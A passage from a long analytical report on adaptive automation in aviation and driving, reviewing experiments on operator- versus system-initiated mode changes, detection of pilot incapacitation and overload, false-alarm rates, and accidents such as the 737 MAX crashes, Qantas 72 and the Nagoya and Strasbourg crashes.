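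However, each press of the button gave only ten seconds of automatic tracking. Most participants used automation for only about 7 per cent of the time, or roughly 19 presses in 45 minutes, but some used it for as much as 40 per cent, or more than 100 presses. A button that left tracking on automatic until the participant chose to resume it would have required far fewer decisions. Bailey and colleagues chose ten seconds because it was the average length of an automatic spell in the EEG experiment, and they accept that a longer period, or one the operator could set, might have worked better.

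They also found that people who switched more often tracked less accurately. The number of switches accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in tracking error. They suggest that deciding when to switch distracted people from tracking, but poor tracking could instead have caused the switching, since people who track badly have more reason to press the button.

### What the brain recordings added

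Bailey and colleagues found that the EEG group reported 20.3 per cent less workload than the button group. This was the only significant difference they found, with none in task performance or awareness of the displays. The researchers still describe the lower workload as a significant benefit of brain-based automation, especially when operators are already busy.

This comparison is weaker than the ones within each experiment because the two groups came from separate experiments and had different schedules of automation. Results from the other two groups also suggest a simpler explanation, that having to decide when to change modes added to workload. The three groups that had no decisions to make reported workload between 58.6 and 63.3, including the people whose mode changed whenever someone else pressed a button. The button users reported a much higher 73.5. A system could probably have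 relieved them of deciding without measuring brain activity, and even a timer might have been enough.

One result in the experiment did favour the EEG system. After each trial, the researchers blanked the screen and asked participants what several displays had shown. Among the partners in the EEG experiment, people whose questionnaire answers suggested they trusted automation too readily remembered less than the others, but in the EEG group such people remembered about as much as everyone else. The system may help people who tend to stop paying attention, but this was one of many interactions the researchers tested, and the result needs to be replicated.

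Another yoked experiment gave clearer support for using EEG. O'Hara and Higgins describe a study by Sebok and colleagues (2003) in which students received help with tracking either when their brain activity indicated high workload, on another person's schedule, or at random. The students whose own workload triggered the help tracked better and reported less workload than both other groups, as one would expect if the timing of help matters. Together, the two studies do not settle whether an EEG system can time help well enough to be worth using.

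Some earlier results look stronger than they are. Bailey and colleagues point out that when Freeman and his co-workers reported better performance with EEG switching, they had compared a system that stabilised engagement with one that deliberately drove it to extremes. That comparison does not show that EEG switching is better than switching by an operator, or than having no adaptive system at all. Prinzel and colleagues compared an EEG system with fully manual tracking and found an improvement of about 15 per cent, but that figure includes the benefit of having any automation.

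### When the operator's choice worked better

Workload can also be higher when the system decides. In an experiment on a simulated industrial process, 36 people trained for three hours and then worked through a four-hour session, partly in noise meant to create stress. In one group, events in the process triggered changes in automation. In another, changes depended on how well participants were performing, and a third group made the changes themselves.

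None of the three arrangements had a clear advantage in performance. But people who made their own mode changes managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either other group.

This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the space bar. Training may be part of the reason, since people can learn more in three hours than in 20 minutes about when automation is worth using. The participants who benefited from choosing in the study by Harris and colleagues had seven hours of training. The type of work may also matter, because tracking needs constant correction and every decision about automation interrupts it, while an industrial process may leave the operator more time to think. A system that changes modes whenever performance drops may also be stressful, because operators learn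 from each change that they are doing badly. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Event-based changes did not bring the same strain. A result against performance-based switching therefore does not count against every kind of system-initiated invocation, and it has very little bearing on a system like Auto GCAS, which responds to the ground rather than to the pilot's performance.

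In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) more directly compared suggesting a change with imposing one. Forty people with no experience of air traffic control directed simulated traffic while monitoring a gauge. When their performance on the gauge indicated that they were overloaded or had capacity to spare, the computer either suggested a change in the automation of the traffic task or made the change without asking. Participants in the automated groups tried both arrangements in separate trials.

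Clamann found that, during automated periods, participants handled traffic significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to do harm when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, because people would have to consider the suggestion on top of demanding mental work, but found no evidence that the effect depended on which part of the work was automated.

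This is some of the best evidence for requiring the operator's consent under overload, since the same people worked under both rules and the computer used the same kind of trigger. It also suggests Rouse's problem may be smaller when the computer detects the need and the operator only has to answer. But if participants sometimes refused a suggestion, the automation would have run only when they wanted help, and that alone could have made those periods go better. The result also applies only to people who were able to reply.

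### Studies that stop short of a comparison

Other experiments often cited in this debate compare flexible automation with fixed levels of automation. O'Hara and Higgins describe a simulated reconnaissance mission that Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser ran in 2009. Students supervised several unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles, planned routes and watched a map for targets that moved. They worked without automation, with automatic target recognition throughout, or with it only when their detection of changes fell below a set level.

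Students detected the most changes with the adaptive system, fewer with constant automation and far fewer with none. They also reported the lowest workload with the adaptive system. It did better than constant automation even though it helped for less of the time. But no group could request help, so the study can't show that the system chose the moment better than the students would have.

Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) also compared performance-triggered automation with constant automation, in a task where participants analysed images from several unmanned aircraft. Participants analysed the images better with performance-triggered automation and rated their workload as lower. In a 2012 follow-up, Calhoun and colleagues again found better performance on the task, but no significant differences in workload or awareness.

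Shaw and colleagues (2010) tested mode changes made by the operator. Students controlled three unmanned aircraft either entirely by hand, with a choice between manual control and partly automatic "scripts", or with full autonomy as a further option. They tracked more targets when they had more options. Having more options didn't help them deal with an event that the automation couldn't handle, though they responded sensibly by automating the unaffected aircraft and controlling the others manually. O'Hara and Higgins note that the improvement in tracking may have come simply from having automation, since the comparison was with fully manual control.

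Some experiments found that system-initiated changes beat constant automation, and others found that operators with a choice beat operators without one. These results can't be compared directly because the tasks, the help provided and the comparison groups all differ. Johnson's meta-analysis found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety, but this doesn't show whether the operator or the system should start the changes.

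The system that prevents the most driving accidents may not be the one drivers prefer. O'Hara and Higgins report a 2014 simulator experiment by Itoh and Inagaki on lane changes into the path of another vehicle. Skilled drivers drove with no support, an alert, a steering wheel that stiffened, or a system that overrode their steering and moved the car to a safe position. The override worked best, while the alert and the stiff wheel gave similar results. Drivers found all the systems acceptable but rated the override lowest.

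Hard protection performed better here than in Inagaki and Itoh's 2006 experiment, where it was no more effective than a warning. The result also strengthens the argument that drivers' preferences are a poor measure of safety. Preferences still matter if drivers can switch the system off, because a slightly less effective system that they leave on may prevent more accidents than a better one that they turn off.

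### How often control should change hands

A system that changes modes in response to workload can switch control back and forth rapidly, which is less likely when the operator makes the change with a button. Suppose the system takes over tracking when the pilot's workload passes a set level. The workload drops, so the system returns the task, which raises the workload again and triggers another takeover. This cycle could repeat every few seconds.

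Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, tested how such rapid changes affect people. Six pilots, averaging about 3,700 flying hours, did the tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks in a simulator. Tracking alternated between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, at three levels of difficulty. Each of the nine combinations of interval and difficulty lasted five minutes. The researchers fixed the timing, so neither the pilots nor a system that measured them decided when to switch.

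Pilots tracked best with the shortest cycles (15 seconds), and significantly better than with 60-second ones, although the researchers had expected the shortest cycles to be the most disruptive. Pilots tended to report more time pressure and mental effort with the shortest cycles, but these differences fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06 and 0.08). The abstract's conclusion that excessively short cycles disrupt performance does not match the tracking results.

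The advantage of short cycles may come mostly from shorter manual spells rather than from frequent switching. Each manual spell was as long as the automatic spell before it, so pilots on the 15-second cycle never had to track for more than 15 seconds at a time. When Scallen and colleagues looked only at the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control, the length of the cycle made no difference. Errors built up later, as the pilots kept tracking. An experiment that combined short manual spells with long automatic ones could test whether frequent switching helps or whether people track better in short bursts.

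When tracking was difficult, pilots tended to manage their fuel less well in the first 15 seconds after taking the tracking task back, although this result was also marginal. Measuring only tracking would miss this possible effect. Of the five pilots who completed a questionnaire afterwards, three said they could not immediately track at their best when they regained control.

Scallen and colleagues suggest automating the fuel task for a few moments while the pilot gets used to tracking again. They also propose a moratorium, a minimum time before control of the same task can change again. This would prevent rapid switching, but it could be dangerous if it applied to every change. A pilot might lose consciousness just after regaining control, and a system designed to take over from an incapacitated pilot would have to do so before the moratorium ended.

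With longer cycles, the problem is loss of attention. Morrison describes experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people did every task by hand for ten minutes, had one automated for ten minutes, and then took it back. Their tracking improved while the computer handled the fuel or monitoring task, and they performed no worse when manual control returned. In another experiment, a task was automated for 40 minutes, manual for ten, and automated for another 40. People became worse at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The manual period restored their monitoring to its original level, but it then declined again at about the same rate.

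This gives the system a reason to hand back a task the operator hasn't asked for. People who are comfortable with automation may not notice their attention slipping, and would have little reason to choose ten minutes of extra work. *Operator versus computer control of adaptive automation* (Molloy, Wong and colleagues, 1993) confirmed that brief returns to manual control can improve monitoring and that the benefit lasts for some time. It found no evidence that the benefit depended on the rule that triggered the switch.

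If the trigger doesn't matter, nobody has to override the operator to get this benefit. A crew could agree before a flight to take a task back every 40 minutes, or the system could remind them and let them choose a convenient moment. Molloy and colleagues also found that cycles could be too long or too short to help, so the schedule may matter more than who controls it.

### Students at a joystick and pilots in trouble

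Most of the participants in these experiments were students or other novices, who risked little more than a lower score by keeping hold of the joystick, as most of the button users preferred to do. Pilots in danger might accept help sooner. They might also be more reluctant to give up control, since they have more skill to rely on and would have to answer for the result. The 7 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much professionals would use automation in an emergency.

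Experience could also change how much effort asking takes. An airline pilot has practised switching an autopilot on and off until it takes very little thought, whereas the students in the study by Bailey and colleagues were learning the tasks and the button together. Even the six pilots in the study by Scallen and colleagues were doing an unfamiliar task, in five-minute trials.

Bailey and colleagues dropped four participants from each of their experiments for being unable to perform the tasks adequately. This is a normal way to remove unusable data, but Rouse thought that people who cannot keep up would also be unable to ask for help, so excluding them could hide an advantage of system-initiated invocation.

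All these participants were also awake and able to respond, though some were overloaded, so the results can't show that an unconscious operator should keep authority. For incapacitation, it would be more useful to know how often a system fails to recognise an unconscious operator and how often it takes over from one who is merely quiet.

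## Whether a system can tell that an operator is incapacitated or overloaded

A system that takes over from operators who need help can miss an operator who needs it or raise a false alarm about one who doesn't. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen et al., 2024), a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes this trade-off in sensors that monitor pilots. Very sensitive settings produce many false warnings, while settings that avoid false warnings warn late. A pilot may have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before the system can report it reliably.

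### Events, performance and models

A system triggered by critical events doesn't observe the operator, so its designer has to assume how each event affects them. When the King Air lost pressure over Colorado, Autoland broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots had put on oxygen masks.

Event triggers can also return work to people who are about to be busy. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators can let a computer carry out control actions during normal operations. O'Hara and Higgins report that the system switches to manual operation when it detects an abnormal condition or a major change, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. This may be reasonable, since the designers intended the automation for normal operations, but the switch doesn't depend on how much the crew has to do at that moment.

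Task performance gives the system some information about the operator's state, but only after a delay. Prinzel quotes an objection by Scerbo, one of Bailey's co-authors, that a system relying on performance would be "entirely reactive". Skilled operators can lengthen the delay because, as Parasuraman and colleagues point out, they can keep up the main task by working harder and neglecting other tasks. Performance on the main task may therefore look fine until shortly before it fails.

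A system can estimate an operator's workload by giving them a minor extra task, where mistakes show how little capacity they have left. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, variations of this secondary-task method are the most reliable measures of workload. Clamann's experiment used a gauge for the extra task. However, the extra task adds some load of its own, and an operator who sensibly ignores it looks the same as one who is overwhelmed.

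The designer must also choose the level of performance at which the mode changes. A single level can produce the kind of rapid switching that Scallen and colleagues tested. Using two levels can reduce this switching. For example, the system might take over a task when a performance score falls below 60 and return it only when the score rises above 80. O'Hara and Higgins found little research on where to set such levels.

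A system could in principle get an earlier warning by using a model to predict what a competent operator would do next and comparing this with what the operator does. If a pilot should have lowered the landing gear by now and hasn't, the system can respond before anything goes wrong. But it can't distinguish a pilot who has forgotten the gear from one who is delaying it for a reason the model leaves out. Models are least likely to cover unusual situations, which are often when operators need help.

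### From brain signal to mode change

Physiological measurements don't require the operator to do anything, which is useful when the job is mostly watching. A supervisor may think hard for several minutes without pressing a button, leaving a performance trigger with almost nothing to measure. In one of the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, the EEG engagement index, a continuous physiological signal, was used to switch the mode of the tracking task.

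Four electrodes on the top and back of the head pick up small voltages. The equipment samples each one 200 times a second and processes 512 samples at a time, or 2.56 seconds of signal. The software tapers the ends of each stretch, because an abrupt cut would create frequencies that were not in the original. A Fourier transform then separates the signal into its frequencies, and the software adds up the power in three bands: theta (4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). The index is

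20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta).

Beta activity tends to be stronger when people are alert, and alpha and theta when they are relaxed or drowsy, so a higher index should indicate more engagement. The index usually lies between 2 and 20. In an invented example, if beta makes up 20 per cent of the total power and alpha and theta together make up 55 per cent, the index is about 7.3. If beta rises to 25 per cent and the combined share of alpha and theta falls to 50 per cent, the index is 10.

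The software calculates the index from the latest 20 seconds of data and updates it every 2 seconds. It leaves out stretches where the voltage is well above the range recorded in tests before the trial, since these probably come from something other than the brain. It then compares the index with a baseline, the participant's average during 20 minutes of practice. To keep engagement steady, the system automates tracking when the index is above the baseline and returns it to the participant when the index is below.

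The 20-second window smooths out noise but delays the response. Suppose the baseline is 8 and the participant's brain activity suddenly changes from a level that gives an index of 6 to one that gives 10. The window contains mostly old data at first, so the index takes roughly ten seconds to pass 8. This delay matters little in a tracking exercise but may be too long for a fighter pilot near the ground.

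A high index also isn't a direct measure of overload, since a pilot who is concentrating hard and coping well may have one. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that a useful measure must also show which kind of capacity is overstretched. A pilot with too much to look at may still be able to take in spoken information, and a system that can't detect the difference may take over the wrong task. They add that the size of a brain response, unlike a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, means little without details of how the researchers recorded it.

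Recent work has moved such measurements from the laboratory into aircraft. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (2025) reports preliminary results in which EEG detected pilots' errors with 87.8 per cent accuracy, even during complex manoeuvres. This is impressive for a noisy environment, but the study measured errors rather than incapacitation or overload. That accuracy would also be too low for a system that acts without asking the pilot. If a detector checked once a minute and wrongly reported a problem in about 12 per cent of checks when the pilot was fine, it would give about seven false alarms an hour.

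### Watching the pilot's heart, face and hands

Incapacitation takes many forms, so it may not be easier to detect than overload. The FAA (2022) reviewed sensing technology for six types, including sudden cardiac death, sleep and epileptic seizures. A heart monitor can detect sudden cardiac death but may not detect a seizure. Rutten and colleagues conclude that no single instrument can measure every aspect of incapacitation.

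Each instrument also has its own faults. A missing heartbeat is a clear sign of incapacitation, but a disturbed signal can look the same. Electrodes on the chest are the most accurate, but pilots may find them intrusive, and even talking can disturb the signal. Wrist devices are more comfortable but less accurate, and the strap must be neither too tight nor too loose. A camera can estimate heart rate from the pilot's face, but only if the light is steady and the pilot is facing it.

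Cameras can also track the driver's eyes, as they do in many newer cars. The software estimates where the driver is looking and how much of the time the eyes are closed. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of a period during which the eyelids are nearly shut. A driver who blinks 15 times a minute, for a fifth of a second each time, has a PERCLOS of 5 per cent. If that driver's eyes then close and stay closed, PERCLOS measured over the last minute takes nine or ten seconds to reach 20 per cent. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels more than 250 metres in that time.

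A measure like this is better at detecting drowsiness, which develops gradually, than a sudden collapse. Designers can add a faster rule that responds to a single long eye closure, but a driver having a seizure may keep their eyes open. It therefore helps to combine camera data with other evidence, such as whether the driver is steering.

The aircraft electronics maker Honeywell is developing a camera system that monitors pilots. In Honeywell's *Detecting Pilot Drowsiness to Make Flying Safer*, Blaha, an engineering supervisor, says simulator tests have shown that the system can reliably detect when a pilot is drowsy, asleep or too unwell to finish the flight. Blaha gives no rate of misses or false alarms. AIN (2025) reports that sunglasses and hats did not impair the system, although Rutten and colleagues say that glasses can disturb eye tracking. An unnamed airline had been testing the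 system on an Airbus A321 for 18 months, and it could enter service after a research project ends in 2026.

Blaha also acknowledged to AIN that medical emergencies are harder to validate in simulation. Researchers can make volunteers drowsy by keeping them awake, but they can't induce strokes, so they would have to wait for real cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses no more than one case in 100, they would need it to recognise about 300 in a row. Rutten and colleagues cite a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, at which 300 cases would take about 670 million hours.

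The US Air Force has taken a more cautious approach with its Integrated Cockpit Sensing system, which it tested on the F-16 in 2024, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Integrated Cockpit Sensing System (ICS)*. Sensors in the pilot's helmet and base layer measure heart rate, breathing, skin temperature and the brain's oxygen supply. The system warns the pilot when a reading is worrying, according to Aerospace Testing International's *US Air Force Flight Tests Pilot Physiological Monitoring System*. A false warning does much less harm than a false takeover, so the Air Force can use sensors that would not be reliable enough to trigger a takeover.

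Some airliners have a simpler monitor that needs no sensors on the pilot. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks when the crew last used certain switches, including the radio transmit button, and displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" if too much time passes. In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a similar device that showed a visual alert, then sounded an alarm after another minute without activity. These devices detect inactivity, which in cruise may only mean that the crew has nothing to do. This weakness is tolerable because a pilot who is well can respond to the message.

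### Combining the evidence

Parasuraman and colleagues suggest combining triggers, but how much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a camera and a heart monitor make errors independently, and each detects 95 per cent of incapacitations and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of flights. If the system acts only when both give an alarm, false alarms fall to one flight in 10,000, but the system detects only about 90 per cent of incapacitations. If it acts when either gives an alarm, it detects more than 99 per cent, but false alarms nearly double.

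These figures are right only if the two instruments fail independently, and often they won't. A pilot who leans over to pick up a chart may turn away from the camera and disturb the heart signal at the same moment. A sensor that monitors the pilot and one that monitors the aircraft are less likely to share a cause of failure. O'Hara and Higgins say that researchers still don't know which combinations of triggers are most reliable.

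### What EASA's study concluded about detection

EASA commissioned its study because manufacturers wanted to let one pilot fly a large airliner during cruise while the other slept. If the pilot at the controls became incapacitated, the aircraft would have to detect it, wake the other pilot and stay safe in the meantime. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, name adequate detection of incapacitation as one of the main challenges. They also cite earlier research suggesting that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, so the waking pilot might not be able to help much at first.

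The study found that equivalent safety between one-pilot and two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpit designs, as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue and drowsiness among the risks that today's cockpit technology could not adequately reduce. The researchers did not have access to every technology the industry was planning, so the finding reflects what manufacturers had shown and does not establish what is possible.

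*Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a medical journal article, similarly says that sensors and algorithms for monitoring incapacitation are unavailable or not reliable enough. ALPA (2025), a North American pilots' union, repeats this claim in its campaign to keep two pilots on the flight deck. The union has an interest in the outcome and relies on the article, so its statement adds little independent evidence.

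A second pilot is a demanding standard for detecting incapacitation, but not a perfect one. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 study of simulated subtle incapacitation in which anyone took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. Pilots also learn a "two communication rule", under which they should strongly suspect incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one when the aircraft has also deviated significantly from its normal flight profile. The rule combines evidence about the person with evidence about the aircraft, much as a hybrid trigger does.

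EASA asked whether detection could replace a second pilot. A detector too unreliable for that could still save an aircraft with only one pilot, or one whose two pilots have both lost consciousness.

### Why most alarms would be false

Most alarms from even a very good detector will be false, because incapacitation is so rare. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, and the detector catches 99 per cent of these cases but gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the other flights. After an alarm, the system prompts the pilot to press a button, and a fit pilot does so 99 per cent of the time.

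| In 100,000 flights | Pilot incapacitated | Pilot fit |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 1 | 99,999 |
| Alarms | 0.99 | About 100 |
| Alarms that nobody answers | 0.99 | About 1 |

Without the prompt, about 1 per cent of alarms are real (0.99 out of 101). A system that took over at every alarm would take control from about 100 fit pilots for each incapacitated one. With the prompt, about half of the remaining activations are real. Adding the button improves the system as much as cutting the detector's false alarms a hundredfold would.

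The assumed rate of incapacitation is, if anything, high. At 0.45 cases per million flight hours, the chance of a medical incapacitation on a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 220,000, and only about 31 per cent of unanswered alarms would be real. However, researchers define incapacitation differently, and there are no reliable figures for partial incapacitation because nobody records it systematically.

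The result also depends on how reliably fit pilots answer. If they answer 90 per cent of prompts, about ten false alarms remain and only 9 per cent of activations are real. Asking twice helps, but a pilot who has taken off a headset will miss both spoken prompts. It is better to change the form of the second prompt, as Volkswagen's system does when it follows its warning sounds with a jolt of the brakes.

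Asking the operator for a response takes time, so this method works better in cruise than near the ground. Boeing's monitor does not display its message below 20,000 feet, during a climb or with the flaps out. In those conditions, the crew are usually busy enough to show that they are awake, and a needless message would distract them.

Whether an even chance of being right is enough depends on what the system does next. It is more than enough for waking another pilot or holding the aircraft level. It is probably also enough for an automatic landing that a fit pilot can cancel, but not for one that nobody can stop.

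### Operators who can still answer

The prompt works because an unconscious pilot can't answer it and a fit one nearly always can. It is much worse at detecting overload, since an overloaded operator can still press a button. Suppose, again with invented figures, that operators are overloaded 5 per cent of the time, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of these periods but gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. About 30 per cent of its alarms would be real, far more than for incapacitation, because overload is much more common.

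Suppose the system asks for a response, and that overloaded operators miss one prompt in five while other operators miss one in ten. If the system acts only when it gets no answer, the operator will actually be overloaded in about 46 per cent of its activations. But it will help only 16 per cent of overloaded operators, because most of them will have answered the prompt.

Answering a prompt also takes attention from operators who have little to spare, and a prompt that only asks whether they are all right gives them no help in return. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, makes a similar point about automation that pilots adjust themselves, which gives already overtaxed pilots another task.

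The system could ask a more useful question, such as whether it should take over the radio. Participants in Clamann's study did better when the computer suggested help than when it imposed it. But asking for permission leaves the decision with the operator and doesn't test the operator's condition.

Some incapacitated people can still respond to a prompt. The International Civil Aviation Organization describes a type of pilot who is "mentally disoriented, mentally incapacitated or obstinate, while physically able and vocally responsive". Lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement well before the pilot loses consciousness. Such a pilot might press the response button and keep flying badly. A harder prompt, such as a short sum, would detect more of these cases, but it would also interrupt fit pilots for longer and produce more false alarms.

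### Control rooms and objections to being monitored

Reactor operators get up, walk about and talk to one another, and O'Hara and Higgins say that such movement can interfere with physiological signals. They also note that these signals can change very quickly, so a system has to combine readings over time before it can set a sensible threshold. They are uncertain whether monitoring these signals would work in an operating control room. They would consider solving these problems a significant advance, because the system could then add automation before performance declined.

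They also point out that very few adaptive systems are in service, so reactor designers have little experience to help them estimate how often an overload detector would be wrong in a real emergency.

Operators may not accept a detector even if it works. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 1992 that pilots might be unwilling to let anyone monitor them in the cockpit. Rutten and colleagues say that European data protection law, national rules on medical confidentiality and refusal by pilots may prevent any monitoring of vital signs with medical devices.

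Pilots have a practical reason to refuse sensors that record their heart or brain activity. According to Rutten and colleagues, medical examinations miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. A sensor that records every flight could reveal a career-ending condition, even if the airline installed it only to detect a collapse. Rutten and colleagues recommend that monitors record only what they need. An activity monitor with a response button easily meets this standard, since it only has to register that somebody is still using the controls.

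## What happens when the wrong party prevails

In some accidents, investigators found that a system had acted on bad information and the crew could not correct it. In others, operators overruled a system that was right, or lost consciousness while the automation carried out their last instructions.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has a control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which Boeing added so that the aircraft would handle like the previous model. It works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) gets too high, MCAS lowers the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The original design relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. It acted without the pilots' approval and did not notify them, which puts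 it above level 7 on Sheridan's scale.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Engineers had fitted it the day before without detecting the error. When the crew retracted the flaps, the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it again with his electric trim switches, but this also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds after he released them. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues count 21 activations before the captain handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough to undo the commands that followed. The aircraft crashed into the sea a minute later, killing all 189 people on board.

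The crew didn't know that MCAS existed. Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual because it worked automatically and because crews already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. A runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, but this one stopped whenever the captain trimmed against it. He was also dealing with a stall warning that shook his control column for most of the flight, and with messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to the FAA (2020), the message that would have pointed to the faulty sensor worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

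The pilots could have overruled MCAS by trimming for longer each time, leaving the flaps out, or using two switches that cut power to the electric trim. However, the most natural response, pulling back on the control column, did not stop it. Pulling back normally interrupts nose-down electric trim, but Boeing had disabled this function while MCAS was active, because MCAS is meant to work when the pilot is pulling. As Barshi and colleagues point out, pilots who didn't know which system was moving the stabiliser couldn't predict whether pulling would help.

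The pilots had about nine minutes between the first activation and the crash. US certification guidance allows pilots at least a second to recognise a failure and, in a climb, three more to begin recovering from it. This crew and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, both responded to the falling nose within about three seconds. But the earlier crew needed three minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to work out that they should cut power to the trim. The guidance reasonably estimated how soon pilots would react, but not how soon they would understand what was happening.

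Knowing about an automated system may not help pilots much if overriding it takes more strength or time than they have. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for cutting off the trim. Barshi and colleagues say the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, "supposedly knew about MCAS". They cut power to the trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser's manual wheel far enough. Power to the electric trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

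Boeing then made three main changes to MCAS: it now compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilot can't counter it with the control column. It still acts without pilot approval. The FAA also required that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure, whereas Boeing's original safety case had relied on pilots to correct the system's mistakes.

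### A nose-down command over the Indian Ocean

Comparing sensors does not always prevent a wrong command. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values in short spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers compared the three units. If one of the two main readings differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike but not for spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers accepted the false reading and pitched the aircraft down.

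The crew knew something was wrong, because the autopilot had disconnected two minutes earlier and warnings had been appearing ever since. But most of the warnings were spurious, and none indicated that the aircraft was about to dive. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

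The pilots diverted and landed safely. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that this flaw could have caused anything worse. The aircraft dropped 650 feet in the first dive, and each command ended by itself before the crew could have diagnosed it. On the Lion Air flight, by contrast, MCAS kept adding to its earlier commands. Designers who cannot rule out wrong commands can limit the harm by keeping them short and preventing them from accumulating.

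Airbus later rewrote the software that processed the readings. In the meantime, according to the ATSB, Airbus gave pilots a procedure for switching off a faulty unit so that other systems would not use its data.

### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking can also act on a false detection, such as when the software mistakes a shadow or an overhead sign for an obstacle. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. The cars' driver-assistance system was controlling the speed at the time, so not all of the complaints involved emergency braking. The agency also began investigating Honda's emergency brake that month, after 278 complaints, and by April 2024 it had extended that inquiry to about three million vehicles.

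When a car brakes unnecessarily on its own, the driver usually sees an empty road and gets little or no warning. In many cars, pressing the accelerator cancels the braking, but the driver must first realise what is happening, and by then the car may have lost much of its speed. The driver behind can't cancel it. This complicates the usual argument about authority, because an operator override doesn't protect other people who have to react to the mode change.

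The complaints show that unwarranted braking happens, but not how often. For the Teslas, they amount to about one for every 1,200 cars, though many drivers never complain, and one complaint may describe several events. Some drivers who thought there was no hazard may have missed one. The complaints also don't show how many collisions the same systems prevented, which a regulator would need to know before deciding that the cars should brake less readily.

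### When the crew chooses the mode

In April 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected go-around mode, which abandons the landing and climbs away. The pilots still wanted to land, so they pushed the control column forward to keep the nose down while the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to raise it. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that the autopilot's design at the time did not let pilots override it by pushing on the column. The aircraft eventually pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

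The crew had just over a minute and a half between selecting the mode and the crash. They could have disconnected the autopilot sooner, and the cockpit display showed the active mode. Gawron (2019) says in *Automation in Aviation* that the crew believed they had completely disengaged the go-around. Airbus had already offered a modification to make the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls in this mode, but the airline had not yet fitted it to this aircraft.

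MCAS caused the same kind of struggle in the opposite direction 24 years later. In both accidents, the pilots worked the elevator, the hinged surface at the back of the tail, while the automation moved the whole stabiliser. The stabiliser is larger and, once it has moved far enough, can overpower the elevator. Pilots can feel the column getting heavier without knowing that another system is working against them. But at Nagoya a pilot's mode change started the trouble, so a rule that only the operator may start mode changes would not have prevented it.

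Nor would such a rule have prevented the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that used vertical speed instead of angle, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. That was almost four times the intended rate, since a 3.3-degree descent at a typical approach speed of 150 knots loses only about 900 feet a minute. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

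This crew had full authority over the mode but did not know which mode they were in. They had about a minute in which they could have stopped the descent by changing the mode or flying by hand, but they did not realise they needed to. Gawron notes that the displays for the two modes looked very similar, and the aircraft did not have a ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them to the mountain.

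### Mode confusion and automation surprise

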